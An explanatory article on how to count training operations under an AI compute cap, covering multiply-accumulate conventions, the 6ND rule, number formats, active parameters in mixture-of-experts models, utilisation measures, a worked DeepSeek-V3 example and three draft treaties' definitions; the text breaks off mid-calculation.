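# How to Count Operations Under a Training-Compute Cap: Number Formats, Sparsity and Hardware Utilisation

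## What one counted operation is

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of arithmetic a developer may use to train an AI model. Training means running large quantities of data through a model and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until its output improves. Nearly all of that work consists of multiplications and additions, so a regulator can count it. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, argued that this count is a useful indicator of risk because more training computation tends to produce more capable models and because a developer can calculate the total before a run begins. European law already attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and drafts of an international treaty would set a limit at 10^24.

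A figure such as 10^24 operations is ambiguous until somebody defines an operation. Two engineers with the same logs can honestly report totals that differ by a factor of two, or twenty. Heim noted that no standard method of measurement existed, but thought exactness mattered little because training runs were growing tenfold at a time. That is reasonable for a threshold that only triggers a closer look. But under a hard cap, developers have a strong incentive to train right up to the limit, so a factor of two in the count decides whether a developer may train on twice as much data.

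### FLOP and FLOP/s

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. The plural is also FLOP and refers to a total. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations a chip performs each second. Heim recommends these spellings to avoid confusion, because many writers use "FLOPs" for the speed, as the online textbook *How to Scale Your Model* points out.

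Speed multiplied by time gives the total number of operations. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) lists 989.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s as the 16-bit peak of the H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip for AI. One hour at that speed comes to 989.4 × 10^12 × 3,600 = 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP. A thousand H100s running constantly at peak would need 281 hours, a little under twelve days, to perform 10^24 FLOP. In practice they run well below peak. Some papers give the total in petaflop/s-days, although the name resembles a speed. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for 86,400 seconds, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

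### Counting a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. For example, a matrix with the rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) can be multiplied by a matrix with the rows (2, 1), (1, 3) and (4, 2). Each entry of the result combines one row of the first matrix with one column of the second. The top-left entry is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 16, which takes three multiplications and two additions. The result has four entries, so the whole product takes 12 multiplications and 8 additions, or 20 operations in all.

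Chips compute each entry by starting with a running total of zero and repeating a single step, the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to the running total. This takes three additions per entry instead of two, which brings the example to 24 operations instead of 20. In general, the product of an m-by-k matrix and a k-by-n matrix has m × n entries, each entry takes k multiply-accumulates, and each multiply-accumulate is two operations, so the total is 2mkn. The extra addition is a large share of the operations in the toy example but a negligible share in real models. When k is 8,192, it is one operation in 16,384.

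The 2 in that formula is a convention. Modern chips carry out the multiplication and the addition as one instruction, rounding only once. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* counts that instruction as two operations, and the peak speeds on chip makers' datasheets usually do the same. But Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some profilers, which are tools for measuring a program's performance, count it as one. A developer who copied such a profiler's output into a compliance report would halve the reported total.

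A chip can also carry out more operations than the mathematics requires. A graphics processor (GPU) divides the result matrix into tiles, often of 128 by 128 entries, and does the full work for every tile, even when the matrix fills only a small part of it. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a matrix slightly too large for its tiles requires 0.39% more operations than one that fits exactly, but the chip executes 50% more.

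### Six operations per parameter per token

In the forward pass of training, the model computes its prediction using matrix products. Each row of the first matrix represents one token, which is a word or fragment of a word, and the second matrix holds parameters. With m tokens and k × n parameters, the product takes 2mkn operations, or 2 × parameters × tokens.

The backward pass computes how each parameter should change to make the prediction better. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives its cost from the chain rule of calculus. For every matrix product in the forward pass there are two in the backward pass:

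- The input matrix, turned on its side, times the matrix of errors gives the correction for each parameter.
- The matrix of errors times the parameter matrix, turned on its side, gives the errors for the layer before.

Both matrix products in the backward pass have the same three dimensions as the original product, so each takes another 2mkn operations. In the toy example, the forward pass takes 24 operations and the backward pass 48, for a total of 72. That is 6 operations per parameter per token, with 6 parameters and 2 tokens. With N parameters and D training tokens, training takes about 6ND operations.

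*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave an early statement of this rule. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), used it to compare the training compute of several models, and *Truncate or Not?* (2026) still calls it the usual convention. Researchers devised this approximation for their own purposes. Kaplan and his colleagues left the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, out of N because this made their trend lines cleaner. Treaty drafters might have other reasons to include or exclude them.

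The 6ND rule also omits attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others in its context, because that step multiplies intermediate results by one another and involves no parameters. *CWM* (2025), the technical report of a code-writing model, puts the extra operations per token at 6 × context length × model width × number of layers. The formula in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts* has 12 in place of 6. It gives twice as many operations because it also counts comparisons with later tokens, which language models usually don't need.

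The omission grows with context length. On the fuller count, How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of attention to everything else as the context length divided by eight times the width. For a model of width 8,192, the ratio is one eighth at a context of 8,192 tokens and reaches one at 65,536. The omission is negligible for short contexts, but a developer who trains on very long documents would under-report substantially with the plain rule.

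It also fails when a model uses the same parameter more than once per token. *Truncate or Not?* studies looped models, which send each token through one block of layers several times. If one forward pass through the block takes v operations, then T forward loops and B backward loops take v × (T + 2B). An ordinary model has one of each, which gives 3v. With eight forward and four backward loops, the same number of parameters takes 16v, more than five times as much. The count for such models therefore has to include every forward and backward pass through the block.

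### Number formats

So far we have counted every operation equally, whatever numbers go into it. But chips can store numbers in many formats, and the format affects how much work an operation takes. A floating-point number has a sign, a significand that carries its digits, and an exponent that sets its scale, in the pattern ± significand × 2^exponent. For example, −6.5 is −1.625 × 2^2, and the significand 1.625 is 1.101 in binary. The significand's first binary digit is 1 for every number except zero and those closest to zero, so the chip doesn't need to store it. More bits in the significand give finer precision, and more bits in the exponent give a wider range.

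| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits | Largest finite value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP8, variant E5M2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 |
| FP8, variant E4M3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 448 |
| FP4, variant E2M1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. INT8 has no exponent and represents the whole numbers from −128 to 127. Strictly speaking, an INT8 multiplication is therefore not a floating-point operation, which is why Heim advises lawmakers to write "operations" without specifying the type.

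Values between −6 and 6 would be useless for training without a shared scaling factor. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's version of FP4 attaches one 8-bit factor to every block of 16 numbers and one 32-bit factor to the whole array. Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.012. With a factor of 0.002, the chip can store it as 6. Another number in the block, 0.0032, becomes 1.6, which rounds to 1.5. Multiplying by the factor then gives 0.003.

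Scaling factors add to the bits stored per number. Sixteen 4-bit numbers and the 8-bit factor they share take 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per number. In a rival industry format, 32 numbers share a factor, so the average is 4.25 bits. A counting rule that depends on bit length would have to state whether both formats count as "4-bit" and whether the multiplications that apply the factors count as operations.

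One multiply-accumulate also commonly mixes two formats, with narrow inputs and a wider running total. Chips use the wider format because the exact product of two numbers has up to twice as many digits as either, and because a long sum loses accuracy when the total grows much larger than the terms. FP16 has 11 significant binary digits, counting the one it does not store, so above 2,048 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2,048 in FP16 gives a result that rounds back to 2,048, so a running sum of ten thousand ones would stop there. Matrix products in large models add up thousands of terms per entry, which makes this a common risk.

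The same goes for integers, since 127 × 127 is 16,129, which is too large for 8 bits. The Apple chips in the benchmark *Investigating the GPU Neural Accelerators on Apple A19/M5* add up INT8 products in a 32-bit integer. An "8-bit operation" is thus often an 8-bit multiplication followed by a 32-bit addition, so a rule based on bit length has to specify which width counts.

### Why narrower numbers run faster

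Halving the number of bits in each number tends to double a chip's peak throughput, the highest speed it can reach in theory for a given format. This is partly because narrower multipliers need smaller circuits. Lemieux and Overton note that the number of logic gates in a multiplier grows with the square of the significand's length, so designers can fit many more narrow multipliers on the same area of silicon. The same wires and memory can also move twice as many numbers per second when each is half as long. Data movement improves only in proportion to the bits saved, which is probably why throughput usually just doubles, even though the multipliers alone might allow more.

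The pattern has exceptions. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, collected datasheet peaks for six GPUs. The peak of NVIDIA's A100 doubles from 156 trillion operations per second in FP32 to 312 trillion in FP16, while that of AMD's MI210 is 181 trillion in both. The FP32 figures reflect a common software setting under which the A100 rounds 32-bit inputs to a 19-bit format before multiplying them, and the MI210 sends them through its BF16 circuits. So a program may store its numbers in 32 bits but multiply them in far fewer, and an inspector who read only the program's declared format would get the width wrong.

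Number formats matter for a cap partly because they affect how many operations a chip can perform per hour. Suppose a developer switches a run from BF16 to FP8 and the chips perform twice as many operations per hour. Under equal counting, where every operation counts as one whatever its format, the run uses up the cap twice as fast. Under bit-weighted counting, where an FP8 operation counts as half an FP16 or BF16 operation, the run uses up the cap at the same rate as before. Real runs complicate the choice because they mix formats. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from Reflection AI, describes weights and intermediate results mainly in BF16, with FP32 for the steps most sensitive to rounding.

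### Mixture-of-experts models and active parameters

Beam is also a mixture-of-experts model, which affects N. In an ordinary model, every token passes through every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with a set of parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The parameters a token passes through are its active parameters. Only these are used in the arithmetic on that token, so N in the 6ND rule is the number of active parameters. The GPT-3 paper already had a column for the fraction of parameters active per token, to account for a model that sent each token through only half of its network.

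Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, and Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens (pretraining is the long first stage on general text). Using active parameters, the total is 6 × 23.4 × 10^9 × 23.8 × 10^12 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all parameters would give 7.2 × 10^25, about 21 times as much and far more than the chips performed. This mistake is easy to make when a developer publishes only the total parameter count. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, uses the total count when the active count is unavailable. That is a tolerable stopgap for a benchmark. In a cap, the same fallback would give developers a strong reason to disclose the active count, and it might be worth having for that reason alone.

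### The model count and the hardware count

The calculation for Beam is an example of a model count, an estimate from the model's architecture and its training data:

total = 6 × (active) parameters × tokens

Epoch AI sets out a second method, which needs no knowledge of the model. This is the hardware count:

total = number of chips × running time × peak throughput × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve. EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* combines both methods in one equation, which sets the hardware's actual speed × training time equal to 6 × parameters × tokens. The two sides agree as long as both cover the same operations.

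The Beam report contains enough data to check this. Pretraining ran for 21.9 days, or 1.89 million seconds, on 6,144 chips with a BF16 peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s each. Running at peak throughout, the chips would have performed 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. They averaged 18% of peak while executing training steps. Only 77% of the running time went into steps that contributed to the final model; the rest went to crashes, restarts, repeating lost work, and 1.7 days when the cluster was used for other purposes. Multiplying the peak total by 0.18 and 0.77 gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about 8% above the model count.

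That is close agreement for two methods that share almost no inputs. Rounding in the 18% could account for roughly a third of the gap. The rest probably comes from averaging over slightly different stretches of the run. Attention does not contribute to the gap, because Reflection's engineers left it out of both figures. They put it at about 2% of the total.

The hardware count is much less reliable when an outsider has to guess the last term, utilisation. Reflection also reports 21% utilisation for steady running. Someone who used that figure without knowing about the interruptions would get 5.5 × 10^24 operations. Assuming full speed would put Beam's pretraining above the European threshold of 10^25, although both careful counts put it at about a third of the threshold.

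### Three meanings of utilisation

Engineers use the word "utilisation" for quantities that can differ by a factor of forty or more on the same chip in the same second.

The Beam calculation uses model FLOP utilisation (MFU). MFU is the number of tokens the system processes per second, multiplied by the operations the model mathematically requires per token, and divided by the system's peak operations per second. It does not count other work the chips do, such as repeating a calculation.

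Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts all executed operations in its numerator. It differs from MFU mainly because of recomputation. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and developers who are short of memory discard these and calculate them again. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) counts a step with full recomputation as four forward passes' worth of work, compared with three for a step without it. At that ratio, a run with an MFU of 30% would have an HFU of 40%. Multiplying the chips' peak operations by MFU gives the number the model needed, while multiplying by HFU gives the number the chips performed. Beam's pretraining involved no recomputation, so its MFU and HFU should be nearly equal.

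The third quantity is the "GPU utilisation" that monitoring software displays. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* defines it as the percentage of time in which at least one kernel, a program on the GPU, was executing. It does not measure how much arithmetic the chip did. A chip can be busy but do very little arithmetic because most of its arithmetic units are waiting for data. *All About Rooflines*, in *How To Scale Your Model*, lists data transfer speed and memory size alongside arithmetic speed as the limits on any computation.

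Enskat and Wiesner measured the gap between these figures in almost 3,000 short training runs. When they fed the chips one text at a time, MFU was around 1%, yet the NVIDIA chips registered as busy 40 to 55% of the time. With 128 texts at a time, MFU rose to between 28 and 44%, and the busy share levelled off near 90%. For AMD's MI210, the recorded busy share was 100% throughout. A hardware count based on the busy share would thus be two to three times too high with 128 texts at a time, which is closer to how developers train large models, and at least forty times too high with one.

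A correct MFU gives the right operation count only if it is multiplied by the same peak used to calculate it. CCL-Bench routinely uses the BF16 peak. If a chip's FP8 peak is twice its BF16 peak, an FP8 run that reaches 40% of the BF16 peak reaches only 20% of the FP8 peak. An inspector who multiplied the 40% by the FP8 peak would therefore double the total.

### What a definition has to settle

Anyone who drafts a cap has to make the following choices, or leave developers to make them:

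- Whether a multiply-accumulate is one operation or two. Two is the usual convention, but a text that omits the point leaves a factor of two open.
- Whether integer operations count.
- Whether operations count equally or in proportion to their bit length. If bit length matters, the drafters also have to specify whose: that of the stored numbers, of the inputs as the chip multiplies them, or of the running total, and with or without the scaling factors.
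- Whether the total covers the operations that the model mathematically requires or those that the chips execute. Recomputation, padding in half-empty tiles, multiplications by zero and work lost in a crash all fall between the two.
- Which parameters go into a model count (active ones only, with or without embeddings), and how to add attention and repeated passes.
- Which method applies when the model count and the hardware count disagree, and, for the hardware count, which peak throughput goes with which measure of utilisation.

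## DeepSeek-V3: one training run counted in different ways

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published almost everything needed to count the operations used to train its mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 NVIDIA H800s. The H800 is an export version of the H100. It has slower 64-bit arithmetic and slower links between chips, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). Neither difference changes the peak rates that matter here, which are 989.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 16-bit formats and twice that in FP8.

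These few figures are enough for five different totals:

| Counting rule | Calculation | Total | Above 10^25? | What the total is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | A count of operations, somewhat low |
| All parameters | 6 × 671 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 | 6.0 × 10^25 | Yes | An error |
| Active parameters, bit-weighted as if every product were FP8 | Half the first total | 1.6 × 10^24 | No | A weighted count, too low |
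| Chip-hours at full 16-bit peak | 2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989.4 × 10^12 | 9.5 × 10^24 | No | What the chips could have done in 16-bit formats |
| Chip-hours at full FP8 peak | Twice the previous total | 1.9 × 10^25 | Yes | An upper bound |

The highest of the five totals is 36 times the lowest. All five are above 10^24, so DeepSeek-V3 would exceed a cap at that level under any of the counting rules. Whether it exceeds the European threshold of 10^25 depends on the rule, and only the erroneous total and the upper bound are above it.

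### Why 6 × 10^25 is impossible

The H800s would have had to run at more than six times their 16-bit peak, or three times their FP8 peak, throughout pretraining to perform 6.0 × 10^25 operations in the reported chip-hours. The total-parameter figure is so high because it counts every parameter the model stores. In most layers of DeepSeek-V3, each token goes through one shared expert and eight of 256 others chosen by a router. The remaining 248 take up memory but do no arithmetic on that token.

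Engineers have made the same mistake when measuring utilisation. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *MoE-CAP* that the usual formula assumes every parameter is active, so it gives a figure three times too high for an expert layer in which only one of three experts is active. Their corrected count for a forward pass adds up the operations of attention, the router and the experts that process each token, including shared experts. The model's configuration file lists the number of experts per token, so an inspector who has the file can work out the active parameters without having watched the run.

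The two hardware totals assume that the chips never fell below peak. Dividing the active-parameter count by them gives the implied utilisation:

- 3.29 × 10^24 / 9.49 × 10^24 = 35% of the 16-bit peak
- 3.29 × 10^24 / 1.90 × 10^25 = 17% of the FP8 peak

Both percentages describe the same chips at the same speed. Only the FP8 total is a true ceiling. Chips that do most of their multiplication in FP8 can exceed their 16-bit peak, although DeepSeek's came nowhere near it. (Datasheets also print a doubled peak for matrices with a fixed pattern of zeros, which would give 3.8 × 10^25.)

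The 16-bit total is also close to the European threshold of 10^25 operations. Including DeepSeek's later training stages, the whole project took 2.788 million chip-hours, or 9.93 × 10^24 operations at the 16-bit peak. That is 0.7% below the threshold, although the run actually used about a third of that many operations.

### What the simple formula leaves out

The simple formula gives 6 × 37 = 222 billion operations (GFLOP) per token. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek put the figure at about 250 GFLOP for a context of 4,096 tokens. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, their figure comes to 3.7 × 10^24 operations, 13% more than the simple formula gives.

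The published dimensions show where the difference comes from. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists the size of each matrix. One expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 entries, or 44 million parameters. Eight experts in each of 58 layers have 20.4 billion parameters in total, and six operations per parameter make 122.6 GFLOP. The same calculation works for the other components, except for the comparisons between tokens, which involve no parameters.

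| Component | Parameters multiplied per token (billions) | GFLOP per token |
|---|---|---|
| Eight routed experts, in 58 layers | 20.4 | 122.6 |
| Shared expert, in 58 layers | 2.6 | 15.3 |
| Ordinary blocks in the first three layers | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| Attention's parameter matrices | 11.4 | 68.5 |
| Output matrix, which scores each possible next token | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| Router | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Attention's comparisons between tokens | none | 30.7 |
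| Total | 36.6 | 250.4 |

The 37 billion active parameters already include the router and the shared expert, so the simple formula covers them. Routing takes little compute in any case, at 0.3% of the total.

The largest omission is the comparison step. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads in each of its 61 layers. For every earlier token, each head multiplies two lists of 192 numbers and adds a weighted list of 128 numbers to a running total. A token in a 4,096-token context has 2,048 earlier tokens on average, so this step takes 2 × (192 + 128) × 2,048 × 128 × 61 = 10.2 GFLOP per token in the forward pass. Including the backward pass triples this to 30.7 GFLOP, or 12% of the total.

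Heim's 2025 study with three co-authors for the European Commission's research service found a smaller error for Llama 3.1, a Meta model in which every parameter is active. The study's detailed calculation differed from the simple formula by about 6%, even though some of the training used much longer contexts. The error can be larger for mixture-of-experts models because using few experts per token reduces the rest of the arithmetic but not the comparisons.

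Zhao and colleagues also report the speed of the run, which allows a check. The cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or 1,542 tokens per chip per second. They give each chip's speed as 385 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and dividing this by 1,542 gives 250 GFLOP per token. They also give a second speed, 432 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which includes comparisons with later tokens. This gives 280 GFLOP per token and 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP for the run. A developer could therefore add 12% to the reported total, or leave it out, without changing the training.

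DeepSeek-V3 also trained with an extra module that predicts the token after next. The module consists of one more layer, a matrix that merges its inputs, and a second pass through the output matrix. Together these use 1.6 billion parameters per token, which adds about 10 GFLOP with attention, or 4% on top of the 250. The components in the table already add up to 250, so Zhao and his colleagues evidently left the module out. It is easy to miss because a developer can discard it after training and it isn't part of the 671 billion parameters. A cap should still count its operations, because they shaped the final model.

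The chips also performed some operations that the model did not mathematically require:

- Padding. Experts receive uneven numbers of tokens, and the chip fills up the last tile of each batch. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips. If each chip handled one 4,096-token sequence at a time, an expert would receive 4,096 × 64 × 8 / 256 = 8,192 tokens on average. With tiles of 128 rows, about 64 rows per expert would be empty. That is 0.8% of the routed experts' work and 0.4% of the total.
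- Recomputation. DeepSeek recomputed some of attention's intermediate results, which adds about 7 GFLOP per token, or just under 3%.
- Scaling factors. In the FP8 products, the chips rescale a partial sum after every 128 multiply-accumulates and add it to a more precise running total. That is roughly 2 extra operations for every 256, or 0.8%.

Including all of these, the chips performed about 270 GFLOP per token, or 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP in total. The defensible equal counts for DeepSeek-V3 range from 3.3 to about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, a spread of roughly 25%. Padding could add far more operations in another system. If a developer reserved a fixed number of places per expert, 25% above the average load, and filled the unused places with zeros, the routed experts would take 25% more operations and the whole run 12% more.

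### How much of the run was FP8

The bit-weighted total of 1.6 × 10^24 is based on assuming that every product had FP8 inputs. DeepSeek used FP8 for the forward and both backward products involving the main parameter matrices. It kept the router, the output matrix and the comparisons between tokens in BF16 or FP32 because these steps are more sensitive to rounding.

In the component table, the FP8 products account for 213.5 of the 250.4 GFLOP per token, or 85%. At half weight, they count as 106.8 GFLOP. If the remaining 36.9 GFLOP all ran in 16-bit formats, they count in full, and the total is 143.7 GFLOP per token, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP for the run. This is about 30% more than the figure in the first table.

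With half as much data, this difference would decide whether the run stayed under a 10^24 cap. The all-FP8 assumption gives 0.8 × 10^24, while the actual mix of formats gives 1.06 × 10^24. A developer who wanted to use bit-weighted counting would therefore have to report the format of each kind of product, not just that the model was "trained in FP8".

Zhao and his colleagues calculated their 38.9% utilisation against the BF16 peak, although most of the arithmetic was FP8. Multiplying that percentage by the FP8 peak would double the total to 7.4 × 10^24 operations.

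### Whether the chip-hours are independent evidence

With the fuller count of 250 GFLOP per token, the implied utilisation is 3.70 × 10^24 / 9.49 × 10^24 = 39%, almost exactly what Zhao and colleagues measured. The chip-hours are probably not a separate measurement, so this match is weaker confirmation than it appears. DeepSeek reports 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that by the 14.8 trillion training tokens gives exactly the published total of 2,664,000. DeepSeek therefore seems to have calculated the total this way rather than taken it from the cluster's logs.

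If so, it leaves out any time the chips spent idle or repeating lost work. DeepSeek reported no rollbacks, so the loss may have been small. But Reflection's Beam spent only 77% of its running time on useful steps. At that rate, DeepSeek would have logged about 3.5 million chip-hours, and the total at the 16-bit peak would have been 1.2 × 10^25 instead of 9.5 × 10^24. An inspector who wants to use the hardware count as a check has to ask for the logged hours.

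*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives another outside estimate for DeepSeek-V3, 2.9 × 10^24 operations, which is 12% below the simple formula's result. It appears to use a rule of thumb of 20 tokens for each of the 671 billion parameters, which gives 13.4 trillion tokens instead of the reported 14.8 trillion and accounts for most of the gap. This agreement is less reassuring because it seems to depend on the rule of thumb happening to come close to the reported token count.

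### The same rules applied to models from 2026

DeepSeek has since published parameter and token counts for newer open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large model, V4-Pro, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a smaller one from September.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 49 billion | 16 billion |
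| All parameters | 671 billion | 1.6 trillion | 748 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 33 trillion | 45 trillion |
| Total with active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| Total with all parameters | 6.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| Active parameters, bit-weighted as if every product were FP8 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| All parameters divided by active parameters | 18 | 33 | 47 |

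The ratio of total to active parameters has grown from 18 to 47. Part of the increase comes from Engram, a set of tables that holds 196 billion of V4.1-Flash's 748 billion parameters. The model looks up a few entries in these tables, which takes almost no arithmetic. Without Engram, the ratio is still 35.

V4.1-Flash also has two figures for active parameters. It uses 8 billion per token when it processes a prompt and 16 billion when it generates an answer, because most prompt tokens can skip most of the work in the upper half of the network. Training normally computes a prediction at every position, so each token passes through both halves and 16 billion is the right figure. A developer who reported 8 billion would be citing a correct figure from the paper's abstract but would halve the operation count.

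The simple formula puts V4-Pro 3% below the European threshold of 10^25 operations. In DeepSeek-V3, the extra prediction module alone added 4% to the count, and attention's comparisons added more. DeepSeek kept the prediction module for V4, so a careful count may well put V4-Pro above the threshold. However, V4-Pro's comparison step needs less computation than V3's, and rounding in the published figures adds an uncertainty of one or two per cent, so we cannot tell from the published totals whether V4-Pro exceeds the threshold.

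The ratio of total to active parameters varies more among other developers' models. Mistral's Large 4 has one trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, a ratio of 20, according to Franzen (2026) in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters and 104 billion active ones, a ratio of 27, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Both ratios are higher than DeepSeek-V3's. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 379 billion parameters and 23.6 billion active ones, a ratio of 16, which is slightly lower than DeepSeek-V3's.

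K2-Horizon's developers also define active parameters differently. Their count of 23.6 billion excludes the input and output matrices. The input matrix is only a lookup table, but the output matrix is used in a multiplication for every token. It has about 1.5 billion parameters, so including it would raise the count by 6%. In the same family's five-billion-parameter model, leaving it out lowers the count by 15%.

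The hardware totals also vary more now, because newer chips support more formats. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model for a South Korean government project, gives a plan of about 70 days on 512 NVIDIA B200 chips, or 3.1 × 10^9 chip-seconds. The B200 has a 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which doubles in FP8 and doubles again in FP4. The planned run therefore had a ceiling of 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit, 1.4 × 10^25 in FP8 or 2.8 × 10^25 in FP4. The highest ceiling is four times the lowest, compared with two times for DeepSeek-V3.

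### Active or total parameters as the legal rule

Heim and his co-authors recommend counting only active parameters, because inactive ones add no operations. This also keeps the model count comparable with the hardware count.

The objection is that inactive parameters still make the model better. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) compares two models trained on the same four trillion tokens. Both had 1.3 billion active parameters, but one was a mixture-of-experts model with 6.9 billion in total. By the simple formula, each run took 3.1 × 10^22 operations. Yet the mixture-of-experts model reached the other's final accuracy after about 500 billion tokens, and so with an eighth of the operations. The usual advantage is probably less than eightfold, because the smaller model was trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter, so many that the later ones can't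 have taught it much. Still, a cap that treats these two runs as equal doesn't account for their difference in capability.

Sarkar, Tang and Zha studied the effect more systematically at Amazon in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026). They trained mixture-of-experts models of many shapes and fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss, its average error in predicting text. For a fixed number of operations, counted with active parameters, the predicted loss kept falling as the share of inactive parameters rose to 98.5%, the highest share they tested. DeepSeek-V3's share is 94.5% and V4-Pro's is 97%.

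In practice, memory and communication between chips limit how sparse a model can be. Sarkar and colleagues found that one small cluster could no longer perform the planned number of operations in the available time once the inactive share passed 96%. Under a legal cap, a developer with plenty of chips would instead be limited by operations, and would have good reason to accept lower utilisation and build a sparser model, since the cap would not count the extra parameters or the idle time.

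Multiplying by total parameters would remove that incentive, but it is also a poor measure of capability. DeepSeek reports that the base version of V4.1-Flash has knowledge, reasoning and coding abilities comparable to V4-Pro's. It used less than half the operations, and the total-parameter count is also about a third lower. DeepSeek credits better training data and more efficient use of parameters, which parameter counts don't measure. In the two-model experiment, the total-parameter rule would not have corrected for the mixture-of-experts model's advantage. It would count 2.1 × 10^22 operations for that model when it matched the finished ordinary model, still fewer than the ordinary model's 3.1 × 10^22.

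Drafters worried about very sparse models would do better to count operations with active parameters and limit stored parameters separately. An inspector can check the number of stored parameters from the size of the model's files. Drafters could also lower the operations cap for sparser models, but somebody would have to justify the size of the reduction. Sarkar and colleagues fitted their formula on models with at most 2.7 billion active parameters, and V4-Pro has eighteen times as many.

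## Three draft treaties and their definitions of the operation

DeepSeek-V3's training mixed FP8 with wider formats, so its total operation count depends on how a treaty treats each format. Three proposals for an international cap, none of them in force, each treat the formats differently.

Miotti wrote a full treaty text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre argued for a cap but did not draft treaty articles. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) for a coalition led by the United States and China.

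| Proposal | Cap on training | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, November 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 32-bit operations |
| Aguirre, March 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 16-bit operations, with conversion factors to follow |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | 10^24 FLOP | FP16-equivalent operations or total operations, whichever is higher |

### Miotti: 32-bit operations

Miotti defines FLOP as "single-precision (32-bit) floating point operations" and does not say how to count operations in other formats. His draft treaty bans systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and requires safeguards above 10^21. Most developers of large models had already moved to 16-bit formats by 2023, so the definition did not match most of the runs it was meant to cover.

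Read literally, it covers only 32-bit operations, and an FP8 or BF16 operation adds nothing to the total. DeepSeek-V3 used 36.9 GFLOP per token outside its FP8 products. Even if all of that had been FP32, the total would be

36.9 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 = 5.5 × 10^23

or about half the cap. If only the router had used FP32, the total would be 9 × 10^21, less than 1% of the cap. A developer who kept FP32 out of training entirely could train a model of any size.

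Even the literal reading is open to dispute, because chips often add the products of low-precision numbers to a 32-bit running total. An inspector could argue that the multiplication is an 8-bit operation but the addition is a 32-bit one. Half of DeepSeek-V3's 3.7 × 10^24 operations would then count, and that half is nearly twice the cap.

The other reading converts every operation to 32-bit equivalents. If the conversion follows bit length, a 16-bit operation counts as a half, an FP8 operation as a quarter and an FP4 operation as an eighth. Assuming that everything outside DeepSeek-V3's FP8 products ran in 16-bit formats, the total is

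(213.5 / 4 + 36.9 / 2) × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 = 1.06 × 10^24

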